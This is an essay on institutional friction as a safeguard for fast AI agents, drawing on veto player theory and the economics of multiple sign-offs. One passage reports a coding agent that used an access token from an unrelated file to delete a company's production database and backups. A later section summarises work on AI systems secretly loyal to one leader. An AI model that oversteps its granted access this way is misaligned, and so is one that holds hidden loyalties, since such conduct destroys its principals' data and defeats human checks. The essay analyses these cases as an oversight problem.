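# Institutional friction as a safeguard when AI decides faster than people

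## Vetoes, waiting periods and sign-off: three ways to slow a decision

Institutional friction is any rule or structure that slows a decision or requires more consent for it, whether or not anyone meant it as a safeguard. Two-chamber parliaments, hospitals, banks and planning offices all have it. People often complain about it, but they also rely on it, mostly without noticing, because a slow decision leaves time for somebody to spot a mistake. Friction has become a more pressing subject as AI agents spread. These are programs that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, sending messages or moving money, and they can finish in seconds work that used to pass through several people.

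### A veto, a wait and a second signature

If a couple own a house jointly, neither can sell it without the other's agreement, so each has a veto. One of them may refuse to sell because she likes living there, even if she doesn't think the sale is a mistake. A veto protects its holder's interests even when everyone has the facts right. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is required for a change.

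A waiting period, or mandatory latency, is a required gap between a decision and its taking effect. Some banks, for example, hold a customer's first payment to a new recipient overnight. Nobody else has to approve the payment, and it goes out automatically in the morning unless the customer cancels it after having second thoughts or noticing a fraud.

Multi-party sign-off requires two or more separate reviewers to approve an action. For example, a small charity might require two trustees to sign each cheque. Both trustees want genuine bills to get paid, and the second is there to notice a wrong amount or a dishonest colleague.

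Vetoes, waiting periods and sign-off can each occur without the others. The joint owner can veto the sale over the phone in ten seconds. The bank's hold can expire without anyone having looked at the payment. Two trustees at the same table can both sign within a minute. A trustee who withholds a signature is technically vetoing the payment too, but the trustee is judging whether the payment is correct, while the joint owner is deciding whether she wants the sale.

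One kind of friction often cannot replace another. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on control over the companies building the most advanced AI, separates three conditions: people inside the organisation with the authority to intervene, independent oversight from outside, and enough time to use either while intervention can still change the outcome. A director who has the authority to halt a system but hears of its actions an hour later lacks the time to intervene. At most AI laboratories, according to the paper, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything."

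All friction favours the status quo, meaning whatever stays in force if nobody approves a change. The status quo can be harmful. A hospital that has not yet approved a better drug keeps giving patients the worse one, and a company keeps running vulnerable software while it reviews the repair.

### False approvals and false refusals

A safeguard can go wrong in two ways. A false approval lets through an action that someone should have stopped. A false refusal blocks an action that should have gone ahead, or delays it until it is too late, as when a legitimate payment clears the day after the deadline.

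Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reviewer sees 1,000 proposed payments, of which 50 are faulty. She has to judge them by signs such as an unfamiliar recipient or an unusually large sum, which plenty of sound payments also show. If she is lenient, she stops 30 of the faulty payments and 20 of the sound ones. If she is strict, she stops 45 faulty ones and 200 sound ones. Being strict therefore prevents 15 more false approvals but causes 180 more false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than twelve times the damage of a false refusal. That may well be true of payments to fraudsters, but it almost certainly isn't true of spelling corrections on a website.

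As long as good and bad actions look partly alike, any level of strictness will let some bad actions through or stop some good ones. Requiring another signature makes a process stricter, and so does a waiting period, which gives time to catch some bad actions but delays some good ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, and bad evidence can increase both. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was using diagnoses that doctors had already made. A more sensitive alarm would have caught more cases but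 produced even more false alerts.

Some kinds of friction also slow people down much more than others. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* reports work by Renée Richardson Gosline and a team at the consultancy Accenture, who gave employees a writing tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. A medium amount of highlighting made people examine the text more closely without slowing them much. This is probably a special case, because the employees already had the text in front of them. Bringing in someone who is busy with other work causes more delay. Removing friction has drawbacks too. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of Amazon's one-click ordering, which removes a useful pause and makes impulsive purchases easy.

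The harm from a false approval depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms depend on. The founder had given a coding agent a routine task. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. This erased the company's production database and its backups. Thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service.

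A company can normally recover from deleting a database because it keeps backups. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the action. It can also depend on how much time has passed, since a bank can often recall a payment in the first hour but seldom after a month. An action that is easy to undo can go ahead at once and be checked afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that the changes they make are reversible, which lets people keep control without approving everything beforehand. But some of the actions people want agents to take are consequential precisely because they are final, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling these back may be impossible.

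False refusals can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies while a treatment awaits approval. Such harm is easy to forget because it often has no identifiable action behind it, whereas harm from a false approval usually does.

### Decisions in seconds, institutions in days

A bill takes weeks or months to pass through a legislature. A company board may meet once a quarter, and a compliance officer might answer the next morning. These delays were tolerable partly because people also wrote proposals slowly. A committee could read in a week roughly what its staff wrote in that time. But AI agents produce proposals and carry out actions far faster than anyone can read about them.

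Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the firm worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that agents' hours had overtaken employees' only that March, and that engineers' code commits, the saved changes to a program, rose fivefold in six months. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of how long an employee would need just to read what their agents produce in a week. Reading it would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, slightly more than a working week, and 424 in engineering and research, more than twice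 the 168 hours in a full week. The study assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, at which 424 hours is more than six million words.

Nobody needs to read every word, and these numbers describe an extreme, since a company that sells agents is likely to use them more than most. But agent use is growing elsewhere too. In a separate analysis of coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic notes that coding agents now work on a proportion of GitHub projects over twice as large as in late 2025.

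In the workforce study, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Making the agents ten times faster would therefore shorten a session by only 18%, while removing the waiting would make it five times as fast. A company in a hurry has far more to gain from taking the person out than from buying a faster model. Much of the waiting is presumably for the next instruction and involves no checking, so the whole 80% should not be counted as a safeguard. But companies face commercial pressure to remove all of the waiting, including the part in which people check the work.

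*Relic* (2026), which describes a system of agents that runs continuously as a kind of organisation, suggests that better displays and summaries can only partly close the gap. In four paired trials, people found the agents' work easier to follow, and understood more of it, through an interface built around a go-between than through a more direct view of the system. They were still too slow to take part in every decision. The paper therefore distinguishes between failing to understand what the agents are doing and understanding it but responding too late. Four trials are very few, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. People can also judge only so many requests in an hour before they start judging out of habit, a condition that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation.

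### Do institutions already slow AI down?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, roughly, that institutions already supply plenty of friction, so the worry may be overdone. Before a new AI method affects the world, they say, someone has to build a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to adapt to it, and each stage has its own speed limit. The limits are tightest where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Regulators enforce many of the limits, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices. Elsewhere, habit is enough to slow adoption. Electric power took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating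 station to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

"AI as Normal Technology" plays down the danger of speed, arguing that fast reactions matter in few real tasks and that in those few, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole. The paper also opposes having a person approve every AI action, because that person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. It favors monitoring, audits, and automatic stops like those stock markets adopted after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

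Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up at most 3.5% of working hours. That is far from six agent hours per human hour, even allowing for how unusual Anthropic is. Their sepsis example also partly counts against them, since hospitals did adopt the faulty tool. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply, disputes their logic, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI does not resemble earlier technologies. That is correct, but it does not establish how quickly the later effects will come.

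The more serious difficulty is that these speed limits apply to the adoption of AI but mostly not to what an AI system does afterwards. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, and one operator, Cruise, lost its licence, but a self-driving car on the road still brakes without asking anybody. Similarly, PocketOS had already adopted its agent, and there was no institutional check on what the agent did to the database.

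Attackers can skip the slow stage, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), because someone who wants to do harm doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) quotes the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant on intruders who moved from one machine to another in 27 seconds and handed over access in 22. Both companies sell protection against such intruders, and two figures are little evidence of how fast the usual attack is. Still, even if an attack were several times slower, a defence that has to wait for a manager's approval would arrive late, and the error to fear would be a false refusal, which blocks a defensive action that should have gone ahead.

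The speed problem is narrower than talk of "machine speed" suggests. It is greatest in software, where agents write and change code all day, in financial trading, and in online accounts, where programs with a valid password or token can act at once. People still set the pace for new medical devices, drug trials, legislation and the rebuilding of large organisations, and probably will for some time.

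Some of that waiting benefits no one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. In a follow-up essay, they blame decades of accumulating veto points for hampering the US government, including its ability to prepare for AI risks. They credit slow institutions with keeping untested models away from patients, but also blame them for leaving schools, hospitals and power grids poorly defended. These views are consistent, but they imply that slowness is neither good nor bad in itself. Anyone who wants to slow AI agents down therefore needs to know when a delay or a required consent catches errors and when it only obstructs.

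## How veto players limit what can change

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the best-known theory of vetoes in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He objected that scholars compared governments in pairs, such as presidential against parliamentary, and so had little to say about countries that differed in several ways at once. He proposed comparing all governments by how easily they can change policy, which he argued depends on how many parties have to agree to a change, how far apart their wishes are, and how united each of them is internally. The theory assumes that people know exactly what they want and what is on offer, so it explains how vetoes block change much better than how they catch errors.

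### Counting the vetoes

A constitution creates what Tsebelis calls institutional veto players. In the United States, a bill needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the president's veto. Partisan veto players come from party politics. If a coalition government needs all three of its parties to survive, a new law needs the agreement of all three too, although no constitution mentions them.

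In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) starts his count of veto players with the bodies that the constitution names. Where the same parties always form the majority in one of those bodies, he counts those parties instead of the body. He then drops any veto player whose wishes make no difference. By this count, Britain has one veto player, the United States has three and Italy has many. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) therefore groups Italy with the United States, despite their different kinds of government and party systems, and expects both to find large changes difficult.

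### An example with parental leave

Suppose a country gives new parents 2 months of paid leave and is considering changing only the length, to anything from 0 to 10 months. Three veto players must all agree to any change. The Liberals want 4 months, Labour wants 5 and the upper house wants 7. Each prefers the length closest to its own ideal, whether longer or shorter.

The current law sets 2 months and the Liberals want 4, so they would accept any figure less than two months away from 4, which means anything between 2 and 6. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, gives the general rule that if the status quo is s, a player whose ideal is x accepts anything between s and 2x − s. Labour would accept anything between 2 and 8, and the upper house anything above 2. All three would accept any figure between 2 and 6 months. This range is the winset, the set of alternatives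 that every required party prefers to the status quo.

If the law already granted 5 months, nothing could replace it, because Labour would block any move away from its ideal. The same is true of every figure from 4 to 7, as long as all three must agree and nobody's wishes change. At 6 months, for instance, the upper house would block a cut and the other two would block an increase.

Suppose the president, who wants 3 months, also gets a veto. She accepts only figures between 2 and 4, so the winset shrinks to that range and the frozen range expands to 3–7 months. A president who wanted 1 month would accept only cuts, so nothing could pass. One who wanted 9 months would allow an increase from 2, but she would block cuts to an 8-month law that the other three would support.

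The last player is the Centre party, which has a full legal veto and wants 6 months. It accepts anything between 2 and 10, which includes every change the other four already accept. Adding its veto therefore leaves the winset at 2 to 4 and the frozen range at 3 to 7.

A veto player whose ideal lies among those of the others adds no constraint, whatever the status quo. Tsebelis calls this absorption. On a single issue, everyone who prefers 3 months to 2 has an ideal above 2.5, the halfway point. Anyone whose ideal lies between two of these ideals is also above 2.5, and so also prefers 3. The same argument works for any pair of policies. It also works when a law settles several issues at once, as long as the added player's ideal lies inside the area that the others' ideals mark out.

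Tsebelis gives the example of France, where the president must sign the government's ordinances but cannot veto laws that parliament passes. When the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp, the signature requirement changes nothing. But when President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws.

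### Approvers who all want the same thing

Because of absorption, a company that adds approvers may not add any veto players. Suppose a firm requires three managers to approve each software release, and all three want the next one out by Friday. Tsebelis would count them as a single veto player. The second and third managers will never block a release that the first would approve, unless one of them notices something the others missed. Noticing problems can be very useful, but it depends on attention and independence, which the right to veto doesn't provide.

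A firm that wants an approver to limit what it does, as well as catch mistakes, needs someone with different goals, such as a security chief who has to answer for break-ins and gets no credit for shipping on time. But she adds no constraint if someone more cautious already has a veto. Similarly, if copies of one AI model approve each other's actions and all have the same aims, a hundred copies constrain a decision no more than one does.

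Removing vetoes makes change easier. For years the governments of the European Community decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced majority voting on many subjects. Tsebelis writes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The rule change was probably not the only cause, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably already wanted the single market.

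### Divided chambers and supermajorities

A group such as a parliament or party can accept proposals that a single person in the same position would refuse, because different majorities can form within it when a law covers several issues. Tsebelis uses a result from the mathematics of voting to put a limit on this. Any proposal that can win a majority lies within d + 2r of the chamber's centre, where d is the distance from the centre to the status quo and r is the radius of the "yolk", a small central circle that is larger in a more divided chamber. If d is 3 and r is 0.2, the limit is 3.4, whereas a single person at the centre would refuse anything more than 3 away. A divided chamber is therefore slightly easier to move than a united one. Tsebelis thinks this helps explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes later passed.

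Supermajority rules reverse the effect. If a change needs two thirds of the votes, a chamber whose members think alike will change policy more readily, and one whose members disagree widely may not change it at all. Such requirements are not always obvious. The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but opponents can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate finish, and ending this filibuster takes three fifths of the senators. The minority party therefore usually has a veto. In some procedures the European Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those present. If a third of them are absent, three quarters of those present must vote yes.

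### Who makes the proposal

The winset contains everything that could pass, but the proposer, whom Tsebelis calls the agenda setter, largely decides what does. With the three original veto players and the law of two months, the Liberals get their 4 months if they can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If Labour made the offer instead, it would get 5 months, and the upper house would get just under 6. Extra vetoes leave the proposer less to choose from. Once the president also has a veto, the outcome is 3 months if she proposes and just under 4 if anyone else does.

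For this reason Tsebelis considers the US Congress more powerful in legislation than the president, who can only sign or reject a finished bill. In parliamentary systems the government has the advantage because it writes most bills. Tsebelis found the same point in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes of the common people earn contempt because they can only block.

An employee who can only approve or reject an AI agent's plans is in the same position as the US president deciding whether to sign a bill. She can block any plan that she thinks is worse than doing nothing. But the agent chooses which acceptable plan to propose, and she will approve even one that she thinks is barely better than nothing. She regains some of the power if she can amend the plan or ask for another.

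### Labour laws in fifteen countries

To test the theory, Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, collected laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. His sources were an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, put the number of significant laws at 75, about five per country. Tsebelis measured how far apart each government's veto players stood, relying mainly on experts' ratings of parties from left to right. Governments whose veto players stood further apart produced fewer significant laws, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the one before.

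The effect was small. According to Ganghof, the most divided government produced on average about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. The result also depends on four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and would not be statistically significant without them. Three of the four lasted a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

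Tsebelis also reports that countries with many veto players pass more laws overall but fewer important ones. A busy legislature may therefore be changing very little, and counting all its laws would make it look more flexible than it is.

### Ganghof's objections and the later evidence

Ganghof doubts that the labour-law test could have counted against the theory. The theory assumes that veto players act on their views about each particular law, but Tsebelis had only general left-right ratings that stayed the same over time. If the test had failed, Ganghof argues, people would more likely have blamed the ratings than the theory. He suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that yields testable claims only when somebody adds assumptions about what the players want. That seems right, since the parental-leave example is logically sound but can't be applied to a real parliament without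 knowing where the parties stand.

People's policy preferences also depend on what they believe a policy will do, and these beliefs can change quickly. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand, whose Labour governments did not in principle favour tax cuts for the rich. Tsebelis took this as evidence that governments with a single veto player adapt fast. But Ganghof points out that the Australian Senate also had a veto. He thinks that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve, and that once the other veto players had too, the number of veto players hardly mattered. If he is right, good evidence can sometimes remove a veto player's opposition without any change in the rules.

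Ganghof also disputes which actors count as veto players. When the governing parties hold fewer than half the seats, Tsebelis does not count the opposition parties, because such a minority government usually sits near the political centre and can find some party to accept its proposals. Ganghof replies that an opposition party may reject a proposal it likes, since voters would give the government the credit. His "sacrifice ratio" is the furthest a party will settle from its ideal, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. The ratio is 1 for parties that care only about policy.

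In the parental-leave example, suppose an opposition party controls the upper house and has a ratio of 0.6. The party wants 7 months of leave and the law gives 2, a gap of 5 months. It will accept a gap of at most 3, so it rejects anything below 4 months. The president, who wants 3 months, gains nothing from 4 or more. The law therefore stays at 2 months, which all the veto players think is too little, because one of them doesn't want to help a rival.

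Tsebelis had defended his way of counting veto players before Ganghof wrote. He accepted that a large coalition could outvote a small member, but argued that ignoring a partner is politically damaging and that minority governments can use parliamentary procedure to get bills passed. Later evidence on this point mostly favours his critics. Angelova and colleagues used more than 1,000 country reports to code about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 West European countries over 20 years. Across all governments, they found no effect of the distance between the parties on the number of reforms. They did find a clear effect in majority governments that needed every party's votes, where the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest to about 14 when they were furthest apart.

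That is far better evidence than 75 laws could provide, and it fits the definition of a veto player. A party that its partners can outvote has no veto, even if it sits in the cabinet, and neither does an approver whom colleagues can bypass, whatever the company's procedures say. Pressure to act also matters. Angelova and colleagues found about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank.

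Comparisons between countries may also mislead because strong vetoes do not always last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as powerful upper houses, when the parties that control them do not usually match those in government. The vetoes that survive may therefore tend to be ones that seldom constrain governments.

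### Good and bad policies alike

Policy stability means that it is difficult to move far from the status quo, whether the status quo is good or bad. Tsebelis calls his position "agnostic" because stability is welcome where the law protects civil rights and harmful where a small minority controls the government, as in South Africa under apartheid. He cites a study of 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s, in which Daniel Treisman found that federal systems, which have more veto players, tended to keep inflation low in rich countries and high in developing ones. He also cites Robert Franzese, who found much the same for budget deficits. Italy, which had large debts, kept running large deficits, while Switzerland kept running small ones.

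Blocking a change may not preserve the status quo. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term, because the result of not deciding can be worse than what came before. A company under attack, for example, can end up worse off while it waits for a manager to approve its defense.

When decision-makers are deadlocked, the decisions also tend to pass to someone else. While European governments needed unanimity, the European Court of Justice advanced integration through rulings that the governments could rarely agree to overturn. The court's role declined after the governments adopted majority voting. Tsebelis expects civil servants to gain similar freedom when the politicians they answer to are deadlocked. Likewise, if a company's approval committee cannot agree on new rules for its AI agents, it may leave the decisions to whoever interprets the old rules.

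Ganghof and Schulze explain in *Institutionen und Vetospieler* that the theory, in its pure form, assumes everyone has complete information and acts strictly on ideology. Nobody misreads a bill or overlooks a clause, so a second reader has no errors to catch. The theory can therefore show that an extra veto makes change harder, but not whether it stops more bad changes than good ones. It also leaves out time, and Tsebelis admits that his framework cannot account for the House of Lords, which had no veto but could kill bills by delaying them until an election.

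### People who carry out orders

A count of formal vetoes leaves out people who have no vote but whose help is needed to carry out a decision. Tsebelis mentions influential ministers and army officials as possible veto players, and sets them aside because not every political system has them. The idea also applies to people much lower in the hierarchy. A president can order troops to fire on a crowd, but the order fails if the troops refuse. A finance director can order a secret payment, but somebody has to enter it in the accounts. A commander can usually replace one soldier who refuses, so no soldier has a veto alone. Enough soldiers have to refuse together to block the order, much as enough legislators have to vote against a bill to defeat it.

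This informal veto is unreliable. Soldiers and clerks often obey orders they think are wrong, out of fear or habit. Leaders also pick guards for their loyalty, and guards who want what the leader wants are absorbed, as any veto player with the same preferences would be. Staff can also obstruct legitimate orders, as when officials stall a reform that voters chose. Still, the informal veto applies to many decisions that no formal rule covers, and it exists without anyone having to design it.

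*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. People trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader needs far fewer willing people. The paper focuses on AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader, and on small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. In Tsebelis's terms, a system trained to act on the leader's preferences sits at the leader's point on the line, so requiring its agreement adds no constraint.

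This could happen much sooner for programmers and clerks than for infantry. The timing also depends on whether the AI systems obey. Davidson and co-authors recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups and check them for hidden loyalties. Such refusals would restore an informal veto, but a thousand soldiers make up their own minds, at least to some extent, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, and the company that trains the model would strongly influence which.

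## How extra sign-offs trade one error for another

Veto player theory assumes that nobody misreads a proposal. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1984; published as a journal article in 1986), instead assumes that everyone in an organisation wants the same result but sometimes misjudges a proposal. Under these assumptions, a second reviewer is useful only for catching the first one's mistakes, and she makes some of her own.

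### Two reviewers who each make mistakes

Suppose a reviewer approves a good action with probability g and a bad one with probability b. The reviewer is useful if g is larger than b. If n such reviewers judge independently and all of them must approve, a good action passes with probability gⁿ and a bad one with probability bⁿ. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy, because each level passes a proposal up to the next and any level can stop it.

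If one approval is enough, an action is blocked only when every reviewer refuses it. A good action then passes with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ and a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. Sah and Stiglitz call this a polyarchy. Markets work this way, since an inventor turned down by one firm can try another.

Suppose one reviewer approves 90% of good actions (g = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (b = 0.2). These figures are invented, and real people who approve AI commands may do much better or worse. If two reviewers must both approve, false approvals fall from 20% to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good actions now pass, so false refusals rise from 10% to 19%. If either reviewer's approval is enough, false approvals instead rise to 36% and false refusals fall to 1%.

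Extra sign-offs probably do the most harm to good ideas that look odd at first. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, recalls that when photocopying became feasible, almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for it, with Xerox the exception. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's now famous paper on pricing financial derivatives before one of them changed its mind. Neither idea would have got far if every company or journal had needed to agree.

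### When a second signature pays

A second signer changes the outcome only when she refuses something that the first has approved. Let a be the share of actions that are bad, L the loss from letting a bad one through, and B the benefit lost by refusing a good one. Of all the actions, the second signer stops a share a·b(1 − b) that are bad and a share (1 − a)·g(1 − g) that are good. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she is worth having if

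a·b(1 − b)·L > (1 − a)·g(1 − g)·B.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are bad. The second signer stops 16 of the 100 bad ones and 891 of the 9,900 good ones. She is worth having only if a bad action does at least 56 times as much harm as a good action does good. This threshold falls to about 11 times if 5% of actions are bad, and rises to about 560 times if 0.1% are bad.

The threshold depends heavily on how often reviewers refuse good actions. If they refused 1% instead of 10%, it would fall from 56 to about 6. It also falls if staff can correct a refused action and resubmit it the next day, because B is then only the benefit lost to the delay. If that loss is a tenth of the full benefit, the threshold again drops to about 6.

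Reviewers' time raises the amount of harm a bad action must do to justify a second sign-off. Suppose a good action is worth $100 and each review costs $5. The second signer has to review the 8,930 actions, out of 10,000, that the first approved, which costs almost $45,000. The second sign-off is then worthwhile only if a bad action does at least about 84 times as much harm as a good one does good.

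Sah and Stiglitz found that the same inequality also determines whether a hierarchy beats a polyarchy. If requiring a second signature does more harm than good, the second reviewer would do more good than harm by hearing appeals, with the power to approve what the first refused. Suppose 1% of actions are bad and a bad one does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. In 10,000 actions, an appeal reviewer approves 891 good ones that the first reviewer refused and lets through 16 more bad ones. The harm from those 16 offsets the benefit of only 320 good ones. She also reviews only the 1,070 actions that the first reviewer refused. For routine, reversible actions, hearing appeals is often a better use of a second reviewer than adding a required signature, though companies seem to think of the role mainly as an extra barrier.

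### Some approvals out of several

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the theory to a committee of n reviewers in which at least k must approve. An action that each reviewer approves with probability p then passes with probability

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. With g = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the errors are as follows.

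| Approvals needed | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 1 of 2 | 36% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Requiring two approvals out of three leads to fewer errors of both kinds than using a single reviewer, and requiring four out of five leads to fewer of both than requiring two out of two. The improvement comes from having more opinions, and the organisation pays for each one. Sah and Stiglitz stress that if reviewing cost nothing, a large enough committee could eliminate almost all errors. A committee whose members all review at once decides sooner than a hierarchy but needs more reviews, because later reviewers in a hierarchy never see what earlier ones refused.

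Sah gives a formula for the best k, which is the smallest number of approvals at which the action is worth taking on average. In the example, each approval multiplies the odds that an action is good by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each refusal divides them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If 1% of actions are bad, the odds start at 99 to 1. After three approvals and two refusals they are about 141 to 1, so the action is worth taking if a bad one does less than 141 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the ratio of harm to good is higher than that, the committee should require four approvals, and if it is above about 5,070, the committee should require all five. With two reviewers, one approval and one refusal leave the odds at 56 to 1, the same as the earlier break-even figure.

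Sah and Stiglitz also prove that the best k rises as the available actions get worse, and that it grows more slowly than the committee does. Requiring everyone to sign may therefore suit a committee of two but be much too strict for a committee of ten. In *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) similarly conclude that small unanimous juries and large non-unanimous ones are alternative ways to reach accurate verdicts.

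### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Reviewers often make the same mistakes, but all these figures assume that their errors are independent. Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary or had the same training will tend to approve the same bad action.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two reviewers with correlated errors. If they let through shares b₁ and b₂ of bad actions, and their errors have correlation ρ, both let through a share

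b₁b₂ + ρ√(b₁(1 − b₁)·b₂(1 − b₂)).

A correlation of 0 gives the independent result, and if two equally accurate reviewers have a correlation of 1, they always err together. For the two-signature rule with g = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and the same correlation on good and bad actions, the results are:

| Correlation | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 15.4% |
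| 0.8 | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Correlation makes the second signer stop fewer bad actions and fewer good ones, in the same proportion, so the break-even ratio would stay at 56 if her time were free. At $5 a review, a correlation of 0.8 raises the ratio from 84 to 195.

The correlation may also be higher for bad actions than for good ones. For example, an attacker might design a payment request to fool anyone who reads it, while reviewers refuse good requests for reasons that differ from person to person. With a correlation of 0.8 on bad actions and 0.2 on good ones, the second signer catches few of the bad actions but still blocks most of the good ones she would block with no correlation. The break-even ratio is then about 223, even if her time is free.

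### Two AI reviewers

If two reviewers run on the same AI model, receive the same input and always give the same verdict, the correlation is 1 and a second signature changes nothing. In practice a model's output varies from run to run, so a second run can catch a little more. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors. A second Claude session found only 8 more, whereas a second review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 29 more.

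GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in that comparison, finding 64 errors on its own, so the result is weaker evidence for using a different company's model than it seems. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of the 145 errors for which Song had complete data, compared with 82. The automatic matching may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because the answer key was in Korean and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the first run in English.

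Gorbett and colleagues tested fifteen openly available models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different classifier, that share rose slightly. In the running example, the same drop in correlation would cut false approvals from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second reviewer with one that lets through half as many bad actions would cut them to 6.3%. When a company chooses a second AI reviewer, the reviewer's accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

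Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39. Under the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), their nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

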